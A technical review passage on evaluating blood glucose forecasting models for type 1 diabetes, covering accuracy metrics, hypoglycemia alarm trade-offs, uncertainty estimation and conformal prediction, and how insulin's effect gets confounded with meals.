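MetaboNet combines 13 public datasets with CGM and insulin records from 1,895 people with type 1 diabetes. For the benchmark, Jeffries and colleagues dropped the datasets without usable carbohydrate records and everyone who injects insulin instead of using a pump. By their counts, this left about 1,200 people, roughly 70% of whom come from an observational study of the Loop app. The results therefore mostly describe people whose insulin delivery was already automated.

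The test set has two parts. About 10% of the people in each dataset appear only in the test set. Of the rest, 10% contribute the earlier half of their records to training and the later half to testing. The main results combine the two parts, but the paper also reports results for each part separately.

| Method | Kind | RMSE, 30 min | RMSE, 60 min | RMSE, 60 min, new people only | MARD, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
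| GluForecast | transformer | 20.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 18.9% |
| LSTM | recurrent | 20.1 | 33.4 | 33.5 | 18.6% |
| UniTS | pretrained, general-purpose | 20.4 | 34.1 | 34.2 | 18.8% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 19.6% |
| Gluformer | transformer | 22.0 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 19.6% |
| Ridge regression | linear | 22.0 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 20.9% |
| No change | repeats the last reading | 26.3 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 22.3% |
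| Straight line | extends the last 15 minutes | 30.6 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 31.5% |

For forecasts 60 minutes ahead, the best model's error is only 20% lower than the error from assuming that glucose will not change. Ridge regression, with about a thousand weights, achieves 60% of that improvement. The error of boosted trees is within 1.3 mg/dL of the best transformer's. Gluformer performed poorly partly because it received only glucose and time, while ridge regression also received insulin and carbohydrates.

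Gaps this small suggest that model architecture is no longer the main limit on accuracy. Much of the remaining error probably comes from events after the forecast is made, such as a snack or a bolus, which no model can predict from past readings. Adding records of earlier insulin and carbohydrates lowered the 30-minute RMSE surprisingly little on average, by 0.1 mg/dL for ridge regression and 0.7 mg/dL for GluForecast, though by more after meals.

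The ranking of the top models is also less certain than it looks. Jeffries and colleagues report confidence intervals of about ±0.05 mg/dL at 30 minutes, so narrow that they probably resampled individual forecasts instead of people. Forecasts made a few minutes apart for the same person share most of their error, so the uncertainty for a new group of people is larger than these intervals indicate. The ranking also depends on the metric, since at 60 minutes the LSTM has a lower MARD than GluForecast but a higher RMSE.

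### What each measure leaves out

RMSE squares the errors before averaging them:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives extra weight to large errors, which suits insulin dosing. If 99 forecasts are off by 10 mg/dL and one is off by 100, the average absolute error is 10.9 mg/dL but the RMSE is 14.1. But squaring removes the sign of each error, so a forecast that is 30 mg/dL too high counts the same as one that is 30 too low, although only the first leads to too much insulin. Two models can even have equal RMSE when one predicts that insulin raises glucose and the other predicts that it lowers it.

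RMSE also averages over glucose levels, so it can hide differences in accuracy between them. In the benchmark, the straight-line forecast was the least accurate method overall, but at horizons up to 30 minutes it was the most accurate when glucose ended up in the lowest range. A likely reason is that training for a low average error pulls uncertain forecasts toward common glucose values, which makes them too high just before a low.

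MARD divides each error by the true value:

$$\text{MARD} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{y_i}$$

An error of 15 mg/dL is 25% at a glucose of 60 mg/dL but only 6% at 250 mg/dL. Percentage error therefore gives more weight to errors at low glucose, but it understates the importance of errors at high glucose, when people take correction doses of insulin. At 300 mg/dL, a 15% error is 45 mg/dL, or almost a full unit of insulin for someone whose correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit.

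Time gain shows whether a forecast arrives in time to be useful, which neither of the other two measures does. To calculate it, a researcher slides the forecast curve back in time until it best matches the recorded one. That shift is the delay, and time gain is the prediction horizon minus the delay. A 60-minute forecast with a 40-minute delay therefore gives 20 minutes of notice. The no-change forecast is the recorded curve delayed by the whole horizon, so its time gain is zero. Time gain leaves out the size of the errors, so a forecast that overshoots every peak and trough can still score well. For this reason, *Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy* (Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues) combines it with RMSE and the detection of high and low glucose.

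Error grids are meant to measure harm directly by plotting each estimate against the reference value and assigning the pair to a zone from A to E. In the Clarke grid, the oldest of the three in common use, zone A contains estimates within 20% of the reference, and zone B contains larger errors that would not cause wrong treatment. Errors in zone C would lead to unnecessary treatment, zone D contains missed lows and highs, and zone E contains lows mistaken for highs or the reverse. The Parkes grid, based on a later expert consensus, ranks its zones by increasing risk. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid* (Klonoff et al., 2024) introduced a newer grid because grids designed for fingerstick meters do not reflect the clinical accuracy of continuous sensors.

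Researchers often report the share of forecasts in zones A and B together as "clinically acceptable". An influential early example is *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* (Kriventsov, Lindsey and Hayeri, 2020), a study by the company behind the app. It covered 6.9 million forecasts for the 500 users who shared the most data in 2019. At 60 minutes, 97.5% of the forecasts fell in Parkes zones A and B, but only 70.6% were in zone A.

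The 97.5% does not establish that Diabits predicted glucose better than simply repeating the last reading. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) tested several forecasters on records from four clinical trials. Assuming no change put between 97.0% and 99.0% of 60-minute forecasts in Parkes zones A and B, depending on the trial. The Diabits users were different people, so the app may still have done better than a repeated reading. On the newer grid, the share of forecasts in zones A and B is also a weak test. At 30 minutes, Jeffries and colleagues found 98.6% of no-change forecasts in those zones, against 99.5% for the best model. Zone A alone separates the two better, at 80.8% and 87.7%.

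The choice of error grid also affects how accurate forecasts appear. When the same 60-minute Diabits forecasts were scored on both grids, 144,512 fell in zone D of the Clarke grid and 9,416 in zone D of the Parkes grid.

All these measures compare a forecast with the glucose later recorded, which reflects anything the person did in the meantime. Someone heading for a low usually eats, so a model trained on that person's record may learn to forecast a recovery, and the person may then see no need to eat. To counter this, the Diabits developers shifted some forecasts toward what would happen if the person did nothing. They consider the adjusted forecasts more useful, although they note that the adjustment typically raises the measured error. Choosing models by RMSE alone would therefore have ruled it out.

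### A dosing error worked through

Because a full correction leaves glucose as far below target as the forecast was too high, RMSE can be turned into a rough risk of lows. With a target of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a forecast of 210 mg/dL gives 2 units, which lower glucose by 100 mg/dL:

| Glucose without the dose | Forecast too high by | Glucose after 2 units |
|---|---|---|
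| 210 mg/dL | 0 | 110 mg/dL |
| 177 mg/dL | 33 | 77 mg/dL |
| 144 mg/dL | 66 | 44 mg/dL |

If a model forecasts a glucose level of 110 mg/dL and the forecast is 33 mg/dL too high, which is the best model's RMSE at 60 minutes, the person's actual level is 77 mg/dL, close to a low. If the forecast is too high by twice that amount, the actual level is 44 mg/dL, which is clinically serious hypoglycemia. Forecasts that are too low by the same amounts would mean actual levels of 143 or 176 mg/dL, which are much less urgent.

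If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 33 mg/dL, glucose would end below 70 after about 11% of such corrections and below 54 after 4 to 5%. The share ending below 70 would be about 14% with the error of ridge regression and about 17% with that of the no-change forecast. A better model reduces the risk, but even the best would be unsafe as the sole basis for full corrections.

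The example assumes that the insulin has finished acting when the forecast period ends, although a bolus acts for hours. It also assumes that the correction factor is exact, that the person eats nothing and has no other active insulin, and that neither the person nor a controller reacts as glucose falls. Real errors are probably larger at high glucose, where people take corrections, and very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies. But a controller that gives only part of the calculated dose and checks again 5 minutes later would cause fewer lows.

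### Rare lows and false alarms

Suppose that a model makes 288 forecasts a day, that 2% of readings are low, and that the model correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About 5.8 forecasts a day should then be positive, and the model catches 5.2 of them. It also raises a false positive for 2% of the other 282, which is 5.6. The share of positive forecasts that are correct is

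$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 0.48$$

About half of the model's predicted lows are false, even though it is right about 98% of the time. A model that never predicted a low would also be right 98% of the time. The share of predicted lows that are false depends on how common lows are. If only 1% of readings were low, more than two-thirds of the predicted lows would be false, and at 4% about a third would be. As diabetes control improves and lows become rarer, a larger share of the same model's warnings will be false.

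Positive forecasts come in runs that a device can group, so the wearer would hear fewer than eleven alarms a day. Namazi and Shakeri's test is closer to real use. They defined a low as at least three consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL, allowed at most one alarm an hour, and tuned each model to give about two false alarms a day. They then counted the lows that had an alarm at least 15 minutes beforehand.

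The models with the lowest RMSE were not always the best at giving timely warning of low glucose. In a trial of the iLet, an automated insulin delivery system, a recurrent network had a 60-minute RMSE of 24.1 mg/dL and gave timely warning of 79% of lows. DLinear, a simple linear model, had a higher RMSE of 26.4 mg/dL but gave timely warning of 86%. DLinear also gave the most warnings in a trial of adolescents and adults who used Control-IQ. A developer who chooses a model for a low-glucose alarm by its RMSE may well choose the wrong one.

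Warnings were also less reliable when a low began within 30 minutes after a bolus. Averaged over models and trials, timely warnings preceded 49.5% of these lows and 67.6% of the others. Two models could give timely warnings for the same share of lows overall, but one that misses lows right after a bolus is more dangerous than one that misses them only at other times.

Rarity also affects training. If 2% of readings are low, a model can reach a good average error while learning little about them. One remedy is a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) that gives errors at low glucose more weight. Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues (2025), in *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting*, call their version GLIMMER. It averages the absolute error *E* separately in each glucose range and then adds the averages:

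$$\text{loss} = w_{\text{low}}\,E_{\text{low}} + E_{\text{in range}} + w_{\text{high}}\,E_{\text{high}}$$

A search procedure chose the weights, which averaged 3.29 for lows and 2.38 for highs in Khamesian and colleagues' better model. Averaging the errors separately for each glucose range has a larger effect than the weights. If 3% of readings are low and 60% are in range, the two together make each low reading count about 66 times as much as each in-range one. The search picked the weights that gave the lowest ordinary RMSE, even though the method is meant to correct a weakness of that measure, and Khamesian and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

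On OhioT1DM, GLIMMER lowered the 60-minute RMSE of a small neural network of about 10,000 weights from 32.0 to 24.0 mg/dL. On AZT1D, a dataset that Khamesian and colleagues collected from 25 people, the RMSE fell from 29.6 to 22.5 mg/dL. They also report that the model detected 98.4% of events on average, but that figure combines lows with the far more common highs, so the model could be much worse at detecting lows.

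In an outside check, Namazi and Shakeri applied the GLIMMER loss to a different network and tested it on people who were not in the training data. The share of lows with a timely warning rose in all four trials, from 39% to 48% among the youngest children but by only one to three percentage points in the other three. RMSE fell slightly in two trials and rose in two. The loss seems to make a model more sensitive to lows, but the large drop in overall error seen with GLIMMER did not recur. That drop may be partly due to GLIMMER's added input features or to the datasets.

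### New people, age groups and datasets

A forecaster in a commercial product has to work for people whose data its developers never had. In the benchmark by Jeffries and colleagues, GluForecast was nearly as accurate for new people as for people whose earlier records were in the training data, with 60-minute RMSEs of 33.2 and 33.0 mg/dL. The no-change forecast showed a similar difference, so the second group's glucose was probably slightly easier to predict.

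A person's own history can still improve forecasts. When Sun and colleagues gave Chronos-2 all of a person's earlier glucose readings instead of the last 12 hours, its 60-minute forecast error fell from 27.1 to 23.9 mg/dL. Adding meals, heart rate and activity lowered the error by only another 0.1 mg/dL. The models in the MetaboNet comparison used at most 15 hours of past data, so they had little chance to improve in this way.

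Age makes a much larger difference. Jeffries and colleagues found that every method was much less accurate for people under 20. The four trials that Namazi and Shakeri used show the same pattern, again with test participants who were not in the training data. In the table, the model with the lowest RMSE does not always give the most timely warnings.

| System and ages | Lowest RMSE, 60 min | No-change RMSE | Reduction | Most lows warned of |
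|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, 14–71 | 22.0 | 27.9 | 21% | 92% |
| Control-IQ, 6–13 | 30.7 | 37.9 | 19% | 60% |
| Control-IQ, 2–5 | 29.5 | 37.7 | 22% | 50% |
| iLet, 6–79 | 24.1 | 31.2 | 23% | 86% |

Namazi and Shakeri trained separate models for each trial, so the weaker results in children do not come from training on adults. Children's no-change errors are larger because their glucose changes more in an hour. The best model's RMSE ranges from 22 to 31 mg/dL, but in every group it is about a fifth lower than the no-change error, as in the MetaboNet comparison. Most of the difference in RMSE between datasets therefore seems to reflect how variable the glucose was. But the absolute result matters more to the parents of a four-year-old, and the best model gave timely warning of only half the lows, with about two false alarms a day.

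For the same reason, GLIMMER's error of 24.0 mg/dL on OhioT1DM does not show that it is more accurate than GluForecast, which had an error of 33.2 mg/dL on MetaboNet. All 12 people in OhioT1DM were in both the training and the test data, and OhioT1DM is not part of the public version of MetaboNet. The sensors, treatments and data processing also differ. Ranking the two models would require testing both on the same records.

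Even scores on the same dataset can be hard to compare. In Cinar and colleagues' table of published results, 60-minute errors on OhioT1DM range from about 4 to 35 mg/dL. An error of 4 is hard to believe because the best MetaboNet model was off by almost 7 mg/dL after only 10 minutes. Smoothed test data or the use of future information is a more likely explanation than a better model. Scores also depend on which people are tested. The Diabits model's 30-minute RMSE ranged from 15.4 to 22.2 mg/dL across the six people in the 2018 release of OhioT1DM, but its average was less than 1 mg/dL better than a linear regression's.

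Jacobs and colleagues wrote consensus guidelines to reduce such problems. Fifteen specialists reviewed 189 papers and agreed on recommendations through several rounds of questions and meetings. They warn that good accuracy is easy to achieve when glucose varies little, as it often does under automated insulin delivery. They therefore recommend testing models on datasets with different glucose variability and reporting how steeply the error rises with variability. A model meant for people on any treatment should be trained and tested on data from all treatments, and the age groups in the training and test sets should match.

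Under the guidelines, nobody should appear in both the training and test data for a model meant for the general population. That overlap is acceptable for a personalized model, and GLIMMER's results should be read as those of a personalized model. Developers should also keep synthetic and interpolated values out of the test scores. Jeffries and colleagues filled gaps of up to 30 minutes by linear interpolation before cutting the records into test sequences, so even their scores probably include some interpolated values.

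### Whether there is a minimum

No regulator or professional body appears to have set a minimum accuracy for glucose forecasts. Existing limits, such as the US rule for integrated CGMs, apply to sensors. *CGM quality, compromised?* (Westgard, 2025) describes seven minimum requirements proposed by a working group of the IFCC, the international federation for laboratory medicine, but these also concern sensors. Jacobs and colleagues call an error of 14–24 mg/dL reasonable for forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead, but they present it as what models can achieve, not as a requirement.

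The accuracy limits for glucose sensors could not simply be applied to forecasts. The US limit requires more than 87% of all sensor readings to be within 20% of the blood glucose value. Clarke zone A uses nearly the same criterion, which 85% of the Diabits forecasts met at 30 minutes but only 67% met at 60 minutes. Those forecasts were also compared with sensor readings, which are easier to match than blood glucose measurements.

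A single error limit in mg/dL would not work well. With a maximum RMSE of 30 mg/dL at 60 minutes, the no-change forecast would pass in the trial of adolescents and adults (27.9), but the best model for children aged 6 to 13 would fail (30.7). A more sensible minimum standard would require models to beat the no-change forecast by a stated amount on the same records. For alarms, it would also limit missed lows and false alarms in each age group. For dosing, it would limit how often forecasts are far too high.

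## Estimating when a forecast should not be trusted

Each insulin dose depends on a single forecast, whose error can differ greatly from the model's average. A model with a 60-minute RMSE of 33 mg/dL may be off by 10 mg/dL on a quiet night and by 80 mg/dL after a restaurant meal. If software could identify the less reliable forecasts in advance, it could give less insulin, ask the wearer about food, or decline to forecast. Several methods estimate the uncertainty of each forecast. Only conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, but glucose data violate its main assumption.

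### Noise and unfamiliar situations

Suppose two people have identical sensor, insulin and meal records up to noon, but one of them has just eaten a sandwich without logging it. An hour later, the one who ate is at 210 mg/dL and the other is at 125. No model could have told the two cases apart from those inputs. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and it also includes sensor error and the effects of unrecorded stress or exercise. Better inputs reduce it, but training on more records of the same kind does not.

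A forecast can also be uncertain because the model's training data included few similar cases. For example, a model trained on adults may be given data from a four-year-old, or from someone running a first marathon. Glucose might be fairly predictable in these situations, but the model has not learned the pattern. This is called epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, and training on more data from such situations reduces it.

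If glucose is noisy but the situation is familiar, the model's predicted range can still be right, and the software can choose a dose that is safe across the whole range. In an unfamiliar situation, the range may be as wrong as the forecast, so it is safer to rely on neither.

### Why a dose needs a range

A forecast of 180 mg/dL could have a 90% interval of 165 to 195 or of 90 to 270. With a target of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the standard formula gives 1.4 units of insulin in both cases, which lowers glucose by 70 mg/dL. Glucose will probably end between 95 and 125 if the interval is narrow, but it could end anywhere between 20 and 200 if the interval is wide, and 20 mg/dL is life-threatening.

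A rule that keeps the lower end of the interval above 70 mg/dL would allow the full 1.4 units when the interval is narrow but only 0.4 units when it is wide. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a bolus filter based on a similar principle.

A dosing rule that relies on a prediction interval is only as reliable as the interval. Forecasts are calibrated when stated and observed frequencies agree, so that 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Intervals that are too narrow are dangerous because they make a full dose look safe. Width also matters, because an interval of 40 to 400 mg/dL would almost always contain the outcome but be useless for dosing.

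### Ensembles, dropout and mixtures

An ensemble is a group of models that a developer trains separately, for instance from different random starting weights. If each model outputs both a forecast and a variance for the noise, the total variance is

$$\text{average of the models' variances} + \text{variance of the models' forecasts}$$

In an ensemble, the average of the models' predicted variances estimates noise, and the disagreement between their forecasts estimates model uncertainty. Ten models need about ten times as much training, storage and computing as one. The result is not guaranteed to be right, because models trained on the same records can make the same mistake.

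A large comparison of glucose models suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor Based Comparative Framework* (Khokhar, Gravino and Palomba, 2026) used records from 736 people with type 1 diabetes. Three models estimated the chance of low or high glucose within 30, 60 and 120 minutes from the previous six hours of readings, at 5.5 million points in time. A sequence model used only the glucose record. A "multimodal digital twin" added demographic details, laboratory results and information about gaps in the record, and a "state-updating digital twin" also carried a running summary of the person from one forecast to the next. The models were tested only on people whose records were not in the training data.

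None of the three models was significantly more accurate than the others, but with only five test groups, no difference could have reached the usual significance threshold. The models disagreed on whether a low was coming in 1.3% of cases at 30 minutes and 3.9% at 120 minutes. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that disagreement could prompt caution or human review. But the models' accuracy scores imply that each was wrong in roughly 8% of the 120-minute cases, so at least half of the errors were probably common to all three, and checking for disagreement would have missed them.

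Monte Carlo dropout uses one network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network does not depend on any single part. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the trained network makes forecasts, and runs the same input through it many times. Five passes might forecast 115, 118, 120, 122 and 125 mg/dL, which have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 3.8.

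That spread reflects model uncertainty but leaves out noise. If the spread is 3.8 mg/dL and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, the total standard deviation is √(3.8² + 20²), or about 20.4 mg/dL, and an interval based on the spread alone is more than five times too narrow. The repeated passes also require a lot of computation for the small chip in a wearable device. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* uses 200 passes for each estimate and still rescales the spread on held-out data before using it.

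A single mean and spread can also misrepresent the possible outcomes. Suppose glucose will be 110 mg/dL if the person has not eaten and 200 if they have, with equal chances. The forecast with the lowest RMSE is 155, which occurs in neither case. Correcting from 155 to 110 takes 0.9 units of insulin, and if the person has not eaten, that dose lowers glucose to 65.

*Gluformer* (Sergazinov, Armandpour and Gaynanova, 2022) was an early attempt to represent cases where glucose could take either of two courses. It ran a transformer several times with dropout on, took a probability curve from each run, and averaged the curves. The average can have two peaks, one for each possible future. On records from 38 people, the averaged curve gave the recorded glucose a much higher likelihood than the same network did with a single bell curve (an average log-likelihood of −2.67 against −12.82). The forecasts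 were hardly more accurate, with typical errors of 7.78% against 7.82%.

Sergazinov and colleagues take the gap in likelihood as a sign that the distribution of glucose outcomes often has several peaks. But the bell curve had to have the same width at every moment, so much of the gain may come from letting the width vary. Like an ensemble, a mixture offers no guarantee for new people. Its stated frequencies closely matched the observed ones, but the test records came from the same 38 people as the training records, and the researchers had removed periods with sudden jumps in the readings.

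### Evidential regression

Deep evidential regression estimates noise and model uncertainty in a single pass. For each future time step, the network outputs the forecast and three further numbers, α, β and ν, which give

$$\text{noise variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{model variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

With α = 3, β = 800 and ν = 4, the noise variance is 400 and the model variance is 100, for a total of 500 and a standard deviation of about 22 mg/dL. Training favors assigning a high probability to the glucose value the sensor later recorded, and it adds a penalty for confident errors. The extra outputs require almost no additional computation.

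The total variance is more reliable than its division into noise and model uncertainty. In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026), Tan and McBeth describe a training loss whose main part depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. This expression equals 1,000 both when β is 500 and ν is 1 and when β is 800 and ν is 4. The network fits the data equally well in both cases and the total variance is 500, but model uncertainty makes up half of the total in the first case and a fifth in the second. Only the penalty, with a weight of 0.01, favors one division over another. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the network recognizes unfamiliar situations.

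Tan and McBeth compared dropout with evidential regression on records from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, who wore a FreeStyle Libre 2 and a fitness watch for at least two weeks. They trained three types of network on the first 60% of each person's record, tuned them on the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The table gives the 60-minute results for the transformer, which performed best, and for ridge regression. Calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage.

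| Method | Calibration error | Correlation of uncertainty with error | Lows detected | Precision–recall score for lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, forecast only | – | – | 63% | – |
| Transformer with dropout | 19 points | 0.29 | 72% | 0.73 |
| Transformer, evidential | 1 point | 0.68 | 89% | 0.85 |
| Ridge regression | 10 points | 0.52 | 88% | 0.74 |

The dropout intervals were too narrow and the ridge regression intervals too wide. Ridge regression still detected almost as many lows as the evidential transformer, probably because its wide intervals often reached below 70 mg/dL. The evidential transformer was clearly better on the precision–recall score, which also accounts for false alarms.

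The comparison is somewhat unfair to dropout. Tan and McBeth took the dropout intervals from the spread of the passes alone, without adding noise, so the intervals would be expected to be too narrow. The evidential network's correlation of 0.68 may also be inflated. Its 60-minute MARD was 8.1%, less than half the best MetaboNet figure, which suggests that the scores average over every step from 5 minutes to an hour. In that case, part of the correlation only reflects that later steps are harder to forecast. And because all 25 people were in both the training and the test data, the good calibration may not carry over to someone new.

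### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed, adds an interval to each forecast from any existing model. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires no assumptions about the model and few about the data.

The simplest version starts with forecasts for cases that the developer kept out of training. Suppose there are 199 of them. The developer sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest and, for a 90% interval, takes the error at position

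$$(199 + 1) \times 0.90 = 180$$

Suppose the 180th smallest of 199 errors is 38 mg/dL. Every new forecast then gets an interval of plus or minus 38 mg/dL, so a forecast of 150 becomes 112 to 188. If the new case is of the same kind as the other 199, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 when all the errors are sorted together. For 180 of those ranks, the error is at most 38 mg/dL, so the interval has a 90% probability of containing the outcome. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model's intervals will be wide.

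*Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* also gives an upper limit on coverage, which is 90.5% for 199 errors. This guarantee is an average over all the sets of 199 errors that the developer might have drawn. With any one set, coverage will typically be about two percentage points above or below 90%. Higher confidence depends on fewer cases, since a 99% interval uses the second largest of the 199 errors. The device needs negligible computation because it only adds and subtracts a stored number.

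The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 200 cases were equally likely to come in any order. Consecutive readings from one person break this assumption because forecasts made a few minutes apart share most of their error. At 5-minute intervals, 199 errors also cover less than 17 hours. If the person spent those hours asleep and at a desk, the 180th smallest error will be too small a bound for the next day's football match, and more readings from the same quiet day would not help.

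A developer can get a strict coverage guarantee by taking one randomly timed forecast from each of 199 people. The guarantee applies to a random moment for a random new person from the same population, but not to each person separately. In practice, researchers use many overlapping windows from far fewer people. *Trustworthy Glucose Forecasting with Physiology-Constrained Neural Dynamics* (Maqsood, Sarwar and colleagues) acknowledges that this violates exchangeability and treats its coverage as something to check on new people, not as a strict guarantee.

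Prediction intervals can achieve their intended coverage on average. In *Risk-Aware Multi-Horizon Glucose Prediction for Type 2 Diabetes*, Lops, Racanelli and colleagues used data from about 20 people to set their intervals and tested them on about 20 others. The 90% intervals contained 89.9% of outcomes at 30 minutes and 90.5% at both 60 and 120 minutes, with total widths of 41, 62 and 92 mg/dL, respectively. Intervals with the same coverage would probably have to be wider in type 1 diabetes, where glucose usually varies more than in type 2.

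Lops and colleagues also used the intervals for alarms. When the system warned whenever an interval reached below 70 mg/dL, it caught 92.5% of lows, compared with 27.6% when it warned only if the forecast itself was below 70. But the intervals had the same width for every forecast at a given horizon, so the first rule is the same as warning when the forecast is below about 90 mg/dL at 30 minutes, 101 at 60 minutes or 116 at 120 minutes. A developer could have set those thresholds without any intervals. The system also warned often, with 21 to 31 alarms a day even at the less cautious settings that caught over 90% of events.

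An interval of constant width cannot show which forecasts to distrust. A common remedy, used by Maqsood and colleagues, is to train the model to output a lower and an upper limit for each case, then move both limits by a fixed margin calculated from held-out data. The intervals can then widen after a meal and narrow overnight, and the coverage guarantee still holds if the cases are exchangeable. Another option is to divide each held-out error by the dropout or evidential spread before sorting the errors. Conformal prediction then corrects the size of an uncertainty estimate that already varies between situations.

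### How average coverage can hide missed lows

Correct coverage overall does not ensure correct coverage where errors are dangerous. Consider 10,000 forecasts, with a low as the outcome in 4% of cases:

| Outcome | Forecasts | Inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Not low | 9,600 | 9,000 | 93.75% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

A company could truthfully advertise 90% coverage for a system whose intervals miss every low. Real systems are unlikely to be this bad, but their intervals probably miss lows more often than other readings, because forecasts tend to be too high just before a low, and so do the intervals centered on them.

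Even an ideal forecaster's 90% intervals would usually cover fewer than 90% of lows, because lows are often unexpected and unexpected outcomes are the ones that fall outside the intervals. Coverage below 90% for lows therefore does not prove a fault. A fairer evaluation would also group forecasts by the information available to the software at the time, such as the current reading and trend, because a well-calibrated system should come close to 90% coverage in those groups.

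*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee correct coverage in every individual situation without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Developers can get a guarantee for a few broad groups by calibrating each one separately, but a 90% interval requires at least nine held-out errors in each group. If 4% of outcomes are low glucose readings, a held-out set of 199 would contain only about eight of them, too few for a 90% interval.

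A model's stated probabilities can be much less accurate for lows than an average across all forecasts suggests. Khokhar and colleagues sorted forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and compared each group's average probability with how often the event happened. Averaged over all six kinds of forecast, the gap was 6 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. It was always below 2.6 points for highs, but 16 to 18 points for lows within 120 minutes.

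Lows followed only 11% of the 120-minute forecasts, so probabilities that were too small can account for at most 11 points of that gap. The rest must come from probabilities that were too large. A likely reason is that training gave the rarer outcome extra weight, which helps a model detect lows but inflates its predicted risk. The models still ranked cases well. About 90% of the time, a case that led to a low had a higher predicted risk than one that did not. Rescaling the probabilities using data from held-out people might therefore remove much of the error without retraining. Until someone does that, an app should not show these percentages to wearers as the chance of a low.

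### Abstaining, and what developers should report

A system that can estimate its own uncertainty can abstain, or withhold a forecast, when the uncertainty is too large. Maqsood and colleagues tested a rule that abstains if the prediction interval extends below 70 mg/dL or is unusually wide. They report that it withheld 5–6% of forecasts, which would be about 14 to 17 a day at one forecast every 5 minutes. In their results, coverage was about one percentage point lower at night than under normal test conditions, and about two points lower when they removed 30% of the glucose readings.

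The method is sensible, but its performance remains uncertain. The reported 60-minute RMSE of 9 to 10 mg/dL is less than a third of the best MetaboNet result. The abstention rate is also hard to reconcile with the rule, which counts an interval as unusually wide if it is wider than 90% of those in the held-out data. If new data resemble the held-out data, that condition alone should withhold about 10% of forecasts.

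The rule also shows why withholding a dose should be separate from withholding a warning. An interval that extends below 70 mg/dL is a good reason to withhold a correction bolus, but it is also when the wearer most needs a warning. A system that gave no output in these cases would miss many lows. Maqsood and colleagues use the same condition to trigger an alarm.

Abstention can also make a model look better than it is, because a developer can improve any accuracy figure by leaving out the hardest cases. Developers should therefore report accuracy both on the forecasts the system kept and on all forecasts, along with how often the system abstained, for how long at a time and in what circumstances. Withholding 5% of a day's forecasts would hardly matter if they were scattered single readings, but if they covered 72 consecutive minutes after dinner, the wearer would have no forecast when deciding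 on a correction.

Developers should report the coverage of their intervals by glucose range, both at the time of the forecast and at the outcome. They should count outcomes below the interval separately from those above it, because only an outcome below the interval means that a dose based on it could be too large. They should also report coverage separately for nights, days and the period after a bolus, when Namazi and Shakeri found warnings of lows less reliable. Coverage should be reported for each person too, because an average of 90% could mean 98% for half of the users and 82% for the other half. Developers should give the width of the intervals in mg/dL beside every coverage figure, at each prediction horizon, because they can reach any level of coverage by making the intervals wide enough.

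## Whether the model has learned what insulin does

Accuracy and coverage scores both come from records of doses that people actually took, and a model can do well on those records while wrongly predicting that more insulin raises glucose.

### How insulin comes to look as if it raises glucose

People usually take insulin with food, and the standard formula makes the meal dose proportional to the carbohydrates. Suppose someone takes 1 unit for every 10 grams. An hour later, each 10 grams has raised glucose by 30 mg/dL and each unit has lowered it by 20. A simple model of the change in glucose is

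$$\text{change} = a \times \text{grams} + b \times \text{units}$$

Because the grams are always ten times the units, the records only determine that 10*a* + *b* = 10. Very different models satisfy this:

| Model | Effect of 1 gram | Effect of 1 unit | 60 grams with 6 units | 2 units without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | +3 | −20 | +60 | −40 |
| Ignores insulin | +1 | 0 | +60 | 0 |
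| Insulin reversed | 0 | +10 | +60 | +20 |

All three models forecast every meal perfectly, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. Carbohydrate-counting errors do not help either, because the person calculates the dose from the same wrong number that enters the record. Unlogged meals make the problem worse because the bolus is then the only trace of the meal. A model that treats insulin as a sign of rising glucose will therefore forecast better than one with the true effects.

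Correction boluses are given without food, but they introduce a second bias. People and controllers give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so extra insulin tends to precede high glucose. Namazi and Shakeri measured this bias in simulated adults using a version of Control-IQ. In ordinary operation, the correlation between insulin delivered and later glucose was about +0.45. When they changed only the insulin, the correlation was −0.93 for basal insulin and −0.90 for boluses.

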